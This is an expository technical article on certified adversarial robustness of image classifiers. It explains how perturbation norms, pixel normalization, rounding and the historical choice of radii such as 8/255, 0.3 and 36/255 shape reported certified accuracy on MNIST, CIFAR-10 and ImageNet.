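# Perturbation radius and input normalization in certified robustness results

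## What a certified radius says and what it leaves unsaid

Certified robustness is a mathematical guarantee that a machine-learning model gives the same answer under every change to its input up to a stated size. Most of the research concerns image classifiers, which are programs, nearly always neural networks, that take an image's pixel values and return one class from a fixed list. Researchers usually report the result as a percentage at a radius, for example 35.84% certified accuracy on CIFAR-10 at ε = 8/255. CIFAR-10 is a standard collection of small colour photographs in ten classes, and ε is the perturbation radius, the largest change the guarantee covers.

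The guarantee matters because ordinary classifiers are fragile. An adversarial perturbation is a change to an image, often too small for a person to notice, chosen to make the classifier err. *Lipschitz Thinking*, a tutorial by Brau, Piras and colleagues (2026), gives an example using a standard network and one CIFAR-10 photograph. The winning class scored 10.2 above the runner-up, but a perturbation of size about 0.07 was enough to remove that lead, on a scale where changing a single colour value from zero to full brightness has size 1.

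A failed attack proves little about a classifier's robustness. *Scalable Verified Training for Provably Robust Image Classification*, by Gowal, Dvijotham and colleagues, gives the example of a handwritten "eight" and a network that seemed robust at ε = 0.1. A strong attack (200 steps of projected gradient descent, restarted from ten random points) failed to change the network's answer, but an exhaustive search found a perturbation that made the network classify the image as a "two".

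### From one image to a percentage

A classifier f is robust at an image x with radius ε if f(x′) = f(x) for every x′ within distance ε of x. A certificate is a radius for which someone has proved this. Some methods compute such a radius directly. Others use a verifier, a program that takes the network, the image and a chosen ε, and either proves robustness or fails to. Running a verifier at several radii approximates the largest radius it can certify for each image. *Auditing Adversarial Robustness with Training-time Canaries* (2026) does this on a grid from 0 to 16/255.

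A certificate establishes that a prediction is stable, which is not the same as correct. A network can be provably, stubbornly wrong. Certified accuracy therefore counts an image only if the classifier gets it right and also has a certificate at the test radius. Here is an invented test set of ten images:

| Image | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 | 6 | 7 | 8 | 9 | 10 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
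| Correct class? | yes | yes | yes | yes | yes | yes | yes | yes | yes | no |
| Largest certified radius, in units of 1/255 | 20 | 14 | 12 | 10 | 9 | 8 | 5 | 3 | 1 | 11 |

Natural accuracy is 90%. At a test radius of 8/255, images 1 to 6 count toward certified accuracy, so it is 60%. Image 10 also has a certificate at that radius, but it is for the wrong class, so the image doesn't count. Older papers report verified error, which is 100% minus certified accuracy, here 40%. It is easy to forget this conversion when comparing papers. For example, the 67.96% that Gowal and colleagues report for CIFAR-10 at 8/255 is a verified error, which corresponds to 32.04% certified accuracy.

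Images 7, 8 and 9 are ambiguous. For each, either an adversarial perturbation of size 8/255 exists, or none exists and the verifier could not prove it. If an attack succeeds on 8 and 9 but not on 7, accuracy under attack is 70%, and the true robust accuracy is 60% or 70%. In general, certified accuracy is a lower bound on true robust accuracy, and accuracy under attack is an upper bound (*LiST*, 2026).

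The two bounds can be very close or very far apart. Melis, Martínez Del Rincón and Sharma (2026), in *Improving Certified Robustness via Adversarial Distillation*, trained the network with the 35.84% certified accuracy quoted above. Its accuracy under attack is 36.69%, so the bounds differ by less than one percentage point. They also trained a network at 2/255 on adversarial examples alone. It withstands attack on 72.41% of images, but its certified accuracy is roughly zero because the verifier could not reach a result for any of the first ten images in 1,000 seconds each. A low certified accuracy can therefore mean that a network is fragile, or only that its robustness is hard to prove.

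### Norms and pixel scales

The distance between an image and a changed copy is a norm of δ, the list of changes to the input values. The ℓ∞ norm is the largest single change, max |δᵢ|. The ℓ2 norm is ordinary Euclidean length, √(Σ δᵢ²). All the inputs within ε of an image form a ball around it. In the ℓ∞ norm this ball is a box, since every value can change by up to ε regardless of the others. In the ℓ2 norm the squared changes can sum to at most ε², so a larger change to one value leaves less room for changes to the others. In *Certified Adversarial Robustness via Randomized Smoothing*, Cohen, Rosenfeld and Kolter (2019) explain that an ℓ2 radius of 1.0 allows a change of 255 grey levels to one pixel, 80 to each of ten pixels, 25 to each of a hundred, or 8 to each of a thousand.

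No single value in an input can change by more than the Euclidean length of the whole perturbation, so the ℓ2 ball of radius ε fits inside the ℓ∞ box of radius ε. A guarantee at 8/255 in ℓ∞ therefore implies one at 8/255 in ℓ2. The converse is false because a perturbation inside the box can have a Euclidean length of up to √d·ε, where d is the number of values in the input, and this is much larger than ε for images with thousands of values.

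The scale of the values matters as much as the norm. Image files usually store each value as a whole number from 0 to 255. Dividing by 255 puts the image in pixel space, where values run from 0 to 1 and one grey level is 1/255. Many training pipelines then subtract a mean and divide by a standard deviation, usually one of each per colour channel, which puts the image in normalized space. *CTBENCH* (Mao, Balauca and Vechev, 2025), a benchmark of training methods, normalizes CIFAR-10 images this way but not those in MNIST, the standard set of handwritten digits. Because the standard deviations are below 1, the same change to an image is a larger number in normalized space than in pixel space.

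The word "normalized" can mislead readers here. Gowal and colleagues specify in a footnote that they measure ε on images "normalized between 0 and 1", by which they mean pixel space. Elsewhere, "normalized" nearly always means that the mean has been subtracted and the result divided by the standard deviation.

### Three ways to get a certificate

Bound-based training developed around interval bound propagation (IBP). The method starts from the box x ± ε and computes, layer by layer, a lower and an upper bound for every value in the network. For a linear layer with weights W and offsets b, a box with centre μ and half-width r becomes a box with centre Wμ + b and half-width |W|r. Mao and colleagues give a toy network, y = 2 − ReLU(x₁ + x₂), where ReLU replaces negative numbers by zero. If both inputs lie between −1 and 1, their sum lies between −2 and 2, the ReLU output between 0 and 2, and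 y between 0 and 2, which proves that y is never negative. With half the radius, the same steps put y between 1 and 2. In a real classifier, the proof succeeds if the lower bound for the correct class is above the upper bounds for all the others. The boxes usually include outputs that the network cannot produce, so training has to make the bounds tight enough to be useful.

In a Lipschitz-constrained network, the output scores change by at most a known constant L times the change in the input. The certified radius then takes almost no computation. In the ℓ2 norm, it is the top class's lead over the runner-up, divided by √2·L. With L = 1 and a lead of 0.3, the radius is about 0.212, or 54/255, so the image would count as certified at a test radius of 36/255 but not at 72/255. The radius is guaranteed only if L is a true upper bound. Brau and colleagues point out that a common numerical method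 for estimating L approaches the right value from below, so stopping it early underestimates L and inflates every radius.

Randomized smoothing works with any classifier. It adds Gaussian noise of standard deviation σ to many copies of the image, runs the classifier on each copy and takes the majority vote. If the top class wins with probability at least p, where p is above one half, the vote cannot change within an ℓ2 radius of σΦ⁻¹(p), where Φ⁻¹ is the inverse of the standard normal distribution function. The smoothing experiment in *Auditing Adversarial Robustness with Training-time Canaries* uses σ = 0.25 and a test radius of 0.25, so an image is certified at that radius when p is at least 84%. The guarantee is statistical because nobody can compute p exactly for a neural network. Cohen and colleagues drew 100,000 noisy copies per image and accepted a 0.1% chance of certifying a radius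 that is too large. With that many copies, the certified radius is only about 3.8σ even if they all agree, so certified accuracy is zero at larger radii.

The families mostly use different norms. IBP needs a box as input, and an ℓ∞ ball is already one. An ℓ2 ball would have to be enclosed in a box, and Mao and colleagues note that for a ball of radius 1, that box would contain every possible image. Deterministic bound-based results are therefore nearly all in ℓ∞, and the Lipschitz and smoothing results in the table below are in ℓ2.

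### A larger radius can only lower the score

If no perturbation within 8/255 changes the answer, then none within 2/255 does either, because the smaller ball lies inside the larger one. So for a fixed network, certified accuracy never rises as the radius grows. In the ten-image example, it is 80% at 2/255, 60% at 8/255 and 10% at 16/255.

*LipNeXt* (Hu, Hu and Fredrikson, 2026) reports lower certified accuracy at larger radii. Its larger Lipschitz-constrained network for CIFAR-10 has a natural accuracy of 85.0% and a certified accuracy of 73.2% at an ℓ2 radius of 36/255, 58.8% at 72/255 and 43.3% at 108/255.

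The published score is therefore too high (or, at best, unaffected) if the real radius is smaller than the stated one, and too low if it is larger. The size of the error depends on how steep the curve is. Testing this network at 36/255 and labelling the result 72/255 would overstate the score by 14.4 points, because the score falls by about 0.4 points for each 1/255 between those two radii. The network's lead over the best earlier result at 36/255 is 2.6 points, so misstating the radius by six or seven 255ths would change the score by about as much as the improvement itself.

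The rule applies to one network tested at several radii, but published tables often do not report results for the same network at each radius. Melis and colleagues report certified accuracies of 65.08% at 2/255 and 35.84% at 8/255 on CIFAR-10, but these come from two networks, each trained for its own radius, with natural accuracies of 79.21% and 53.69%. The gap between the certified accuracies therefore reflects both the larger test radius and the different training.

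### What "certified at 8/255" leaves open

A certified radius of 8/255 does not specify the norm. Most readers will assume ℓ∞, since 8/255 is a standard ℓ∞ radius, but authors also write ℓ2 radii as fractions of 255. An ℓ2 guarantee at 8/255 would be far weaker than an ℓ∞ guarantee at the same radius.

A certified radius of 8/255 does not identify the pixel scale. If the radius applies after normalization, it permits a change of less than eight grey levels in the actual image, and the reported score is higher than it would be for a radius of 8/255 on the original pixels.

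The input box can also extend past the valid pixel range. A black pixel has the value 0, so with ε = 8/255 its interval runs from −8/255 to 8/255, though no real image has negative pixel values. Gowal et al. and Melis et al. both write the box as x ± ε, without clipping it to [0, 1]. Clipping leaves a smaller set of inputs to verify, so it can raise certified accuracy but not lower it. The effect should matter most for images with many pixels at or near the extremes, such as MNIST digits, which are mostly pure black background.

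Finally, a certified radius does not specify the training radius, so two networks "certified at 0.1" may have been trained quite differently. The training radius does not change what the certificate covers, but it affects the network being certified. Gowal and colleagues state that the two radii need not be equal, and Mao and colleagues trained at 0.2 for their MNIST results at 0.1.

The table lists the most common test radii. Besides MNIST and CIFAR-10, it includes SVHN (photographed house numbers), CIFAR-100 (like CIFAR-10, but with a hundred classes), ImageNet (photographs in a thousand classes) and TinyImageNet (a reduced version of ImageNet). The smoothing radii for MNIST and CIFAR-10 come from *Towards Strong Certified Defense with Universal Asymmetric Randomization* (2025).

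| Dataset | Norm | Test radii | Example |
|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST | ℓ∞ | 0.1, 0.3 | Mao and colleagues |
| MNIST | ℓ2 | 0.25 to 2.25 in steps of 0.25 (smoothing) | *Towards Strong Certified Defense with Universal Asymmetric Randomization* |
| SVHN | ℓ∞ | 0.01 | Gowal and colleagues |
| CIFAR-10 | ℓ∞ | 2/255, 8/255 | Melis and colleagues |
| CIFAR-10 | ℓ2 | 36/255, 72/255, 108/255 (Lipschitz) | Hu and colleagues |
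| CIFAR-10 | ℓ2 | 0.25 to 2.25 in steps of 0.25 (smoothing) | *Towards Strong Certified Defense with Universal Asymmetric Randomization* |
| CIFAR-100 | ℓ2 | 36/255, 72/255, 108/255 (Lipschitz) | Hu and colleagues |
| TinyImageNet | ℓ∞ | 1/255 | Melis and colleagues |
| TinyImageNet | ℓ2 | 36/255, 72/255, 108/255 (Lipschitz) | Hu and colleagues |
| ImageNet, reduced to 64×64 pixels | ℓ∞ | 1/255 | Gowal and colleagues |
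| ImageNet | ℓ2 | 36/255 (Lipschitz) | Hu and colleagues |
| ImageNet | ℓ2 | 0.5, 1, 2, 3 (smoothing) | Cohen and colleagues |

On ImageNet, the usual radius is 36/255 for Lipschitz methods and 1 for randomized smoothing, which is about seven times as large. Hu and colleagues trained a separate network for each radius, and their best certified accuracy is 41.2% at 36/255 and 22.4% at 1.

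## Where the standard ℓ∞ radii come from and how large they are

Certified robustness researchers took the largest standard ℓ∞ radii on MNIST (0.3) and CIFAR-10 (8/255) from research on attacks. The smaller standard radii (0.1 on MNIST, 2/255 on CIFAR-10, 0.01 on SVHN and 1/255 on reduced versions of ImageNet) come from early certification papers. The researchers who chose these values gave little or no reason for the exact numbers.

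### MNIST: 0.1 and 0.3

Two concurrent papers reported the first results of certified training at a radius of 0.1. Wong and Kolter (2017), in *Provable Defenses against Adversarial Examples via the Convex Outer Adversarial Polytope*, enclosed all the outputs a network could produce for a given input box in a larger convex region. They then trained the network to make the correct class score highest everywhere in that region, and reached 94.18% certified accuracy. Raghunathan, Steinhardt and Liang (2018), in *Certified Defenses against Adversarial Examples*, used a smaller network with one hidden layer. They bounded how steeply its scores could change anywhere in the box, and certified 65% of the test digits.

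Raghunathan and colleagues concede that an "imperceptible" change is hard to define, and they treat a limit on the ℓ∞ norm as a common stand-in. That explains the choice of norm but not the value 0.1, for which Wong and Kolter give no argument. They also used 0.1 on Fashion-MNIST (small grey pictures of clothing), 0.05 on motion-sensor data and 0.01 on SVHN. On MNIST, 0.1 was at least ambitious, since their method could certify correctly classified digits in a normally trained network only up to a radius of about 0.007, less than two grey levels.

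The radius 0.3 comes from Mądry, Makelov and colleagues (2017), in *Towards Deep Learning Models Resistant to Adversarial Attacks*. They used adversarial training, which means searching for a harmful perturbation of each training image and then training on the perturbed image. Their MNIST network, trained and tested at 0.3, kept 89.3% accuracy under the strongest attack they tried, 100 steps of projected gradient descent with 20 restarts. They wanted the allowed perturbations to capture perceptual similarity but did not derive 0.3 from any measurement of it.

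Wong, Metzen and colleagues then reported certificates at both radii in *Scaling provable adversarial defenses* (2018). Their best single network at 0.1 had a certified accuracy of 96.33%. At 0.3, the best certified accuracy was 56.90%, and natural accuracy fell to 85.13%.

### CIFAR-10: 8/255 and 2/255

The CIFAR-10 value also comes from Mądry and colleagues. They used a radius of 8 on the 0 to 255 colour scale, which is 8/255 in pixel space, and their network kept 45.8% accuracy under attack. A year later, Wong and colleagues called 8/255 "the amount typically considered in empirical works".

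Training for certificates at that radius greatly reduced accuracy. The best single network that Wong and colleagues trained for 8/255 had a certified accuracy of 21.78% and a natural accuracy of 28.67%. It misclassified about seven in ten unaltered photographs, so it was of little use even with a guarantee. Their best single network at 2/255 was a usable classifier, with a certified accuracy of 53.89% and a natural accuracy of 68.28%.

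They credit the previous best result for CIFAR-10 at 2/255, a certified accuracy of 20%, to *A Dual Approach to Scalable Verification of Deep Networks* (Dvijotham, Stanforth and colleagues, 2018). That paper was about verifying existing networks, and it measured radii in grey levels ("pixel units"). Dvijotham and colleagues believed their CIFAR-10 bounds were the first non-trivial ones, but admitted that the network was rather poor.

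Neither group gives a reason for choosing 2/255 where it presents its results. It was probably the radius at which certificates on CIFAR-10 first became informative. In tests on networks with smooth activation functions, the verifier of Dvijotham and colleagues gave nearly tight bounds up to about two grey levels, and the method of Wong and colleagues left a usable CIFAR-10 classifier at 2/255 but not at 8/255. If this inference is right, the choice of 2/255 reflects what the methods of 2018 could do and has no particular connection to human vision or to any attacker.

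### SVHN and the reduced versions of ImageNet

The SVHN radius of 0.01 comes from Wong and Kolter, who wanted a deep classifier for real-world images with some provable guarantee, not the best possible accuracy. They report a certified accuracy of 59.33% at this radius in their results table but 57.91% in their text.

Gowal and colleagues trained the first network with a non-trivial certificate on ImageNet, using images reduced to 64×64 pixels and a radius of 1/255. (Their 2018 preprint was titled *On the Effectiveness of Interval Bound Propagation for Training Verifiably Robust Models*.) Certified accuracy was 6.13%, against 0.1% for guessing among the thousand classes. Melis and colleagues use the same radius on TinyImageNet. This radius is one grey level, the smallest change possible in an ordinary stored image, so any smaller ℓ∞ radius would cover no other stored image.

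The next table converts each radius to grey levels and gives an early certified result for it. The "whole levels" column gives the largest change the radius allows if pixel values must remain whole numbers from 0 to 255.

| Dataset | Radius | Grey levels | Whole levels | Early result | Certified accuracy | Natural accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST | 0.1 | 25.5 | 25 | Wong and Kolter | 94.18% | 98.20% |
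| MNIST | 0.3 | 76.5 | 76 | Wong and colleagues | 56.90% | 85.13% |
| SVHN | 0.01 | 2.55 | 2 | Wong and Kolter | 59.33% | 79.62% |
| CIFAR-10 | 2/255 | 2 | 2 | Wong and colleagues | 53.89% | 68.28% |
| CIFAR-10 | 8/255 | 8 | 8 | Wong and colleagues | 21.78% | 28.67% |
| ImageNet, 64×64 | 1/255 | 1 | 1 | Gowal and colleagues | 6.13% | 15.96% |

A perturbation at the larger MNIST radius can change a pixel by nearly ten times as much as one at the larger CIFAR-10 radius. The small radii for SVHN and CIFAR-10, 0.01 and 2/255, permit exactly the same changes to images stored with 8-bit pixel values. However, a verifier has to cover the whole continuous box, so 0.01 is still harder to certify.

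### Why a radius of 0.3 is feasible on MNIST

Most pixels in an MNIST digit are close to black (0) or close to white (1). A perturbation of 0.3 can raise a black pixel to at most 0.3 and lower a white one to no less than 0.7. These ranges do not overlap, so a network can first remove the perturbation by thresholding the pixels.

A first layer built from two ReLUs is enough:

t(x) = [ReLU(x − 0.3) − ReLU(x − 0.7)] / 0.4

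This gives 0 for any x up to 0.3 and 1 for any x of 0.7 or more. In interval bound propagation, a black pixel enters the layer as the interval from 0 to 0.3 and leaves it as the single value 0, so it adds no uncertainty to later layers. For an image of purely black and white pixels, a suitable threshold would remove the perturbation at any radius below 0.5.

Real digits also have grey pixels along the edges of the strokes, which keep the problem from being trivial. A pixel of value 0.5 has the interval from 0.2 to 0.8, and t maps this to the interval from 0 to 1, making the pixel completely uncertain.

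Networks trained at 0.3 do learn such thresholds. Mądry and colleagues inspected the MNIST network described above and found that it used only three of its 32 first-layer filters, each of which acted as a threshold. *Predicting Adversarial Examples with High Confidence* (2018) also reports that the network's entire first layer scales and thresholds its input. Mądry and colleagues saw accuracy under attack drop sharply for perturbations just above 0.3. In the other study, researchers removed the 0.3 limit on attacks and found perturbations on which the network did worse than an undefended one.

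Wong and Kolter remark that turning MNIST inputs into pure black and white is a reasonable defence, and that Fashion-MNIST is the harder dataset. With the same architecture and the same radius of 0.1, their certified accuracy was 65.47% on Fashion-MNIST, against 94.18% on MNIST. (Not all of the difference comes from thresholding. Clothing is harder to classify in the first place, and natural accuracy was 78.27%.)

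This shortcut doesn't work on photographs, because their colour values spread over the whole range. Wherever the network puts a threshold, some values will lie close enough for a small perturbation to push them across. The threshold would also erase shading that the classifier needs. A certified accuracy at 0.3 on MNIST is therefore not a guide to how the same method would perform on photographs, even at a much smaller radius.

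### Whether the radii are too large

Some radii are too large for any classifier. Discussing an earlier paper that reported 70% accuracy at a radius of 0.7, Mądry and colleagues noted that if a perturbation may change each pixel by more than 0.5, an attacker can turn every image into the same uniform grey. The reported 70% therefore cannot be accuracy under the worst perturbation.

The argument limits certified accuracy at radii of 0.5 or more. Every pixel value lies within 0.5 of the middle value, so at these radii the ball around every image contains the grey image. A classifier gives the grey image one label, so its certificates can be correct only for images of that class, which make up at most 10% of the CIFAR-10 test set and about 11% of the MNIST test set.

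The same reasoning applies to any two images with different labels. If their ℓ∞ distance is D, their average is a valid image at distance D/2 from each. When ε is at least D/2, the average lies in both ε-balls, and no classifier can give it both labels. Both images can therefore have correct certificates only if ε is less than D/2.

Yang, Rashtchian and colleagues (2020) measured these distances in *A Closer Look at Accuracy vs. Robustness*. The closest pair of differently labelled training images was 0.737 apart on MNIST and 0.212 on CIFAR-10. Half of that distance is about 0.37 for MNIST and 0.106 (about 27/255) for CIFAR-10.

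| Dataset | Smallest distance between classes | Half of it | Largest standard radius |
|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST | 0.737 | 0.369 | 0.3 |
| CIFAR-10 | 0.212 | 0.106 (27/255) | 8/255 |

So no two CIFAR-10 training images are close enough to rule out perfect robustness at 8/255, and the margin is large. The distances therefore don't limit certified accuracy to less than 100% at that radius. Overlapping balls cannot explain low published figures, such as the 35.84% of Melis and colleagues, although a classifier that exists in principle may still be very hard to learn from 50,000 photographs. The margin is smaller on MNIST. The distances allow perfect robustness at radius 0.3 but not at 0.4, which Gowal and colleagues also tested, because at least one pair of training digits has overlapping balls at that size.

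This test is lenient for two reasons. The ℓ∞ distance depends only on the pixel that differs most, so two images that look alike can still be far apart. The test also considers only images in the dataset, and a person might change their mind about a digit long before it has moved halfway to another digit in that dataset.

In *Fundamental Tradeoffs between Invariance and Sensitivity to Adversarial Perturbations*, Tramèr, Behrmann and colleagues (2020) altered MNIST digits to resemble another class, changing no pixel by more than the allowed ℓ∞ radius, and asked people to label the results. Their automatic procedure changed the label people gave for 21% of the digits at a radius of 0.3 and for 39% at 0.4. Manual work on the alterations raised these shares to 26% and 88%.

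Because of these perturbations, a certificate can guarantee a wrong answer. If a network has a certificate for a "three" at radius 0.3, it must also answer "three" for every altered version within that radius, including one that people read as an "eight".

If people change their label for 21% of digits at 0.3, and that rate holds for the whole MNIST test set, then a classifier that always agreed with people could hold certificates for at most about 79% of the digits. Gowal and colleagues report 91.95% certified accuracy at 0.3, so at least about 13% of the digits have a certificate that covers an image people would label differently. At 0.4 the ceiling falls to about 61% and they report 85.12%, so the share is at least about 24%. Raising certified accuracy above these ceilings makes the classifier keep its label on more images that people would label differently, without making it more correct.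 This is much less of a problem at 0.1, where a change of 25 grey levels leaves black and white pixels far apart.

One can also object to fixed ℓ∞ balls of any size. Wong and Kolter, who did much to establish the convention, note that attackers have fooled face recognition with specially made glasses and image classifiers with simple rotations. Glasses change a few pixels a lot, and even a small rotation can turn a black pixel at the edge of a stroke white. Neither change fits inside a ball of radius 8/255 or even 0.3. A ball can therefore leave out changes that people would ignore, even when it is large enough to include images with a different meaning.

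### The rounding of 8/255

As a decimal, 8/255 is 0.03137, but papers do not always use that value. In *Training Verified Learners with Learned Verifiers*, Dvijotham, Gowal and colleagues (2018) tested their CIFAR-10 networks at 0.03, which they describe as "roughly" an attack of 8 on the scale from 0 to 255. The exact figure is 7.65. When Gowal and colleagues listed this result among others at 8/255, they noted in a footnote that its radius was slightly smaller.

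| Radius as written | In units of 1/255 | Largest whole-level change |
|---|---|---|
| 0.03 | 7.65 | 7 |
| 0.031 | 7.905 | 7 |
| 8/255 | 8 | 8 |
| 0.0314 | 8.007 | 8 |

For stored images, rounding 8/255 to 0.03 or 0.031 removes a whole grey level from the guarantee. The effect on a published score is harder to estimate because the usual tables give certified accuracy only at 2/255 and 8/255. Between those radii, certified accuracy falls by 3.0 points per 1/255 in the results of Gowal and colleagues and by 5.4 points in the single-network results of Wong and colleagues. At these rates, a radius of 0.03, which is 0.35/255 too small, would raise certified accuracy by between one and two points. This is a crude estimate, since the figures at the two radii come from different networks.

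An error of one or two points does not change the ranking in some comparisons. The main CIFAR-10 network of Dvijotham and colleagues has a certified accuracy of 26.67% at the rounded-down radius, and the network of Gowal and colleagues has 32.04% at the full 8/255. The second network is ahead by 5.4 points even at the larger radius, so correcting the rounding could only increase its lead.

Other comparisons are too close for that. Dvijotham and colleagues also report a network with 29.21% certified accuracy at 0.03. Wong and colleagues report 29.05% at 8/255 for a cascade, a chain of networks in which each handles only the images that the earlier ones could not certify. On paper the first result is better by 0.16 points. The likely effect of rounding is several times as large and favours the first result, so at equal radii the order could well be the other way round. (Dvijotham and colleagues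 obtained the 29.21% with a quick verifier. A slower one might raise it, which makes the true order even less certain.)

These entries also differ slightly in that Dvijotham and colleagues evaluated their networks on only the central 28×28 pixels of each 32×32 photograph. Cropping gave the networks less of each image to work with, but it does not weaken the guarantee, because changes to the removed border cannot affect the networks' output.

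The MNIST radii don't raise this difficulty, because everyone writes them as decimals. In their earlier paper on verification, Dvijotham and colleagues instead convert from decimals to grey levels, and equate 0.1 with 26 grey levels when the exact value is 25.5.

### Why researchers keep these radii

The best argument for keeping old radii is that they make results from different years comparable. MNIST at 0.1 shows this well:

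| Result at radius 0.1 on MNIST | Certified accuracy | Natural accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| Raghunathan and colleagues | 65% | 95.8% |
| Wong and Kolter | 94.18% | 98.20% |
| Dvijotham and colleagues | 95.56% | 98.80% |
| Wong and colleagues, single network | 96.33% | 98.92% |
| Gowal and colleagues | 97.77% | 98.94% |

If each group had chosen a radius to suit its own method, nobody could have used these numbers to measure progress. A group could also have easily made a new method look good by choosing a radius at which older methods had never been tested. A fixed radius prevents this, even if its value is arbitrary.

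Almost half of the apparent progress in the last step of the table came from something other than the training method of Gowal and colleagues. They verified their networks with an exact solver, which is slower than the bounds used in training but proves robustness for more images. When they retrained networks with the method of Wong and colleagues and verified them with the same solver, certified accuracy was 96.99%, compared with the originally published 96.33%. That reduces the lead of their own method from 1.44 points to 0.78.

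A fixed radius can also become too easy a test to separate good methods, as 0.1 now is on MNIST. The last network in the table has a certified accuracy only 1.17 points below its natural accuracy. Attacks succeeded on 2.11% of the images and its verified error is 2.23%, so better verification of that network could add at most 0.12 points to its certified accuracy, or 12 of the 10,000 test digits. The obvious replacement, 0.3, is the radius at which perturbations start to change what people see.

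Reporting results at more radii would keep the old comparisons and reduce the dependence on any single radius. Gowal and colleagues did this on MNIST, testing each network at radii from 0 to 0.45 and plotting the whole curve. On CIFAR-10 they reported only 2/255 and 8/255, and methods can rank differently at these two radii.

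## The ℓ2 radius 36/255 and its relation to other ℓ2 radii

The standard ℓ2 radius on CIFAR-10, 36/255, comes from an appendix to the 2018 paper by Wong and colleagues. Unlike the ℓ∞ radii, it was derived from a formula, which was meant to give the ℓ2 ball about the same volume as the ℓ∞ box in the paper's main experiments. But the formula gives 36/255 only if one ignores the three colour channels, and gives about 62.5/255 if one includes them.

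### Matching the volumes

The same number is a much weaker test in ℓ2 than in ℓ∞, a problem that *Analysis of classifiers' robustness to adversarial perturbations* (2015) had already discussed. Its proposed solution was to choose the ℓ2 radius that gives both regions the same volume, so that a difference between the norms could not simply reflect the size of the region. Wong and colleagues used a simple version of the idea:

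ε₂ = √(d/π) · ε∞

Here d is the number of input values. They describe the formula as an overestimate within a constant factor.

An MNIST digit has 28 × 28 = 784 values, so the conversion factor √(784/π) is about 15.8, and an ℓ∞ radius of 0.1 becomes an ℓ2 radius of 1.58. This is roughly half the reported minimum ℓ2 distance between any two digits in the dataset, 3.24.

For CIFAR-10 they started from 2/255 and reported 36/255. The result depends on what one counts as an input value:

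| Values counted | d | √(d/π) | ℓ2 radius for ε∞ = 2/255 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 32 × 32 pixels, three colours each | 3,072 | 31.27 | 62.5/255 |
| 32 × 32 pixels, colours ignored | 1,024 | 18.05 | 36.1/255 |

Wong and colleagues do not say which d they used, so the missing factor of √3 is inferred from the arithmetic, but it is hard to see how else the formula could give 36. In *Empirically Measuring Concentration*, Mahloujifar, Zhang and colleagues (2019) applied the same rule to CIFAR-10 and got 0.2453, or 62.5/255. They credit the rule to Wong and colleagues but, where they apply it, don't mention that the earlier result was different. The mismatch seems to have drawn little comment since.

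The larger CIFAR-10 network that Hu and colleagues trained without extra data scores 73.2% at 36/255 and 58.8% at 72/255. Linear interpolation between these scores gives about 62.6% at 62.5/255, so the headline figure for this network would be roughly ten points lower if the original calculation had included the colour channels.

### The exact equal-volume radius

An ℓ∞ box of radius ε∞ has sides of length 2ε∞, so its volume is (2ε∞)^d. The volume of an ℓ2 ball of radius ε₂ is π^(d/2) · ε₂^d / Γ(d/2 + 1), where Γ is the gamma function, an extension of the factorial to non-integers. Setting the two equal and solving for ε₂ gives

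ε₂ = (2/√π) · Γ(d/2 + 1)^(1/d) · ε∞,

which *Robust Neural Networks using Randomized Adversarial Training* (2019) also uses. For large d, Stirling's approximation turns Γ(d/2 + 1)^(1/d) into √(d/2e), where e is about 2.718. The radius is then approximately

ε₂ ≈ √(2d/(πe)) · ε∞.

The simple formula is therefore too large by a factor of √(e/2), or about 1.17, at any high dimension.

| Dataset | ℓ∞ radius | Exact equal-volume radius | Simple formula | Published radius |
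|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST | 0.1 | 1.36 | 1.58 | 1.58 |
| CIFAR-10 | 2/255 | 54/255 | 62.5/255 | 36/255 |

The published MNIST radius is about 16% too large for equal volume, and the CIFAR-10 radius is about 33% too small. Volume grows with the d-th power of the radius, so the ℓ2 ball of radius 36/255 has only about 10⁻⁵³⁴ of the volume of the box it was supposed to match. But even a 1% increase in the radius multiplies the volume of a CIFAR-10 ball by about 10¹³, so volume ratios are a poor measure of how different two tests are in practice.

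### Why equal volume does not mean equal difficulty

Even at equal volume, the ℓ∞ box and the ℓ2 ball contain almost entirely different perturbations. A random point in the CIFAR-10 box of radius 2/255 changes each value by between −2 and 2 grey levels, with an average squared change of 4/3. Over 3,072 values the squares sum to about 4,096, so the perturbation has an ℓ2 length of about 64/255. The standard deviation of this length is only about half a grey level, so nearly every point of the box lies outside the equal-volume ball of radius 54/255.

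*Advocating for Multiple Defense Strategies against Adversarial Examples* (2020) has a theorem to this effect: as the dimension grows, the share of the box that lies inside the equal-volume ball goes to zero. (The paper's bound on this share for CIFAR-10, 10⁻⁵⁷⁸, is too small. If one shrinks the box to 84% of its width, about half of the smaller box lies inside the ball, and that half alone makes up about 10⁻²³⁴ of the full box.)

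At the published radius of 36/255, the ℓ2 ball neither contains the ℓ∞ box of radius 2/255 nor fits inside it. The ball allows a single value to change by 36 grey levels, while the box allows only 2. The corners of the box, where every value changes by 2 grey levels, are at an ℓ2 distance of (2/255) × √3072, or about 111/255, which is about three times the radius of the ball. The largest ℓ∞ box that fits inside the ball has a radius of only 0.65/255. In images stored as whole grey levels, each changed value adds at least 1 to the sum of squared changes, which the ball limits to 36² = 1,296. An ℓ2 perturbation within this radius can therefore alter at most 1,296 of the 3,072 values, while the box allows all of them to change.

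Wong and colleagues trained the same architectures for both norms, which allows a direct comparison of single networks:

| Dataset and network | ℓ∞ radius | Certified accuracy | ℓ2 radius | Certified accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST, large | 0.1 | 96.33% | 1.58 | 44.53% |
| CIFAR-10, residual | 2/255 | 53.89% | 36/255 | 51.96% |

The scores on CIFAR-10 are close, but on MNIST the ℓ2 score is less than half the ℓ∞ score. Thresholding probably explains part of this. It removes an ℓ∞ perturbation of 0.1 from nearly black and nearly white pixels, but an ℓ2 perturbation of length 1.58 can turn two pixels from black to white, or push nine past the middle value. The ℓ2 radius is also large relative to the spacing of the digits. Balls of radius 1.58 around two digits 3.24 apart are 0.08 from touching, whereas an ℓ∞ radius of 0.1 is about a quarter of the radius at which boxes around differently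 labelled digits begin to overlap.

The training method also accounts for some of the gap. Wong and colleagues raised certified accuracy at the same radius of 1.58 from 43.52% to 75.58% by using a cascade of small networks instead of a single one.

Mahloujifar and colleagues compared the norms without training a classifier. They searched for a set of images that a hypothetical classifier could get wrong. The set had to make up at least a chosen share of the data and have few other images within the perturbation radius. On CIFAR-10, the best set they found for ℓ∞ grew from 5.72% of test images to 8.13% when they included everything within 2/255. For ℓ2 at 0.2453, the best set grew only from 5.16% to 5.53%. On MNIST, the expanded sets made up 3.64% of test images for ℓ∞ at 0.1 and 2.19% for ℓ2 at 1.58.

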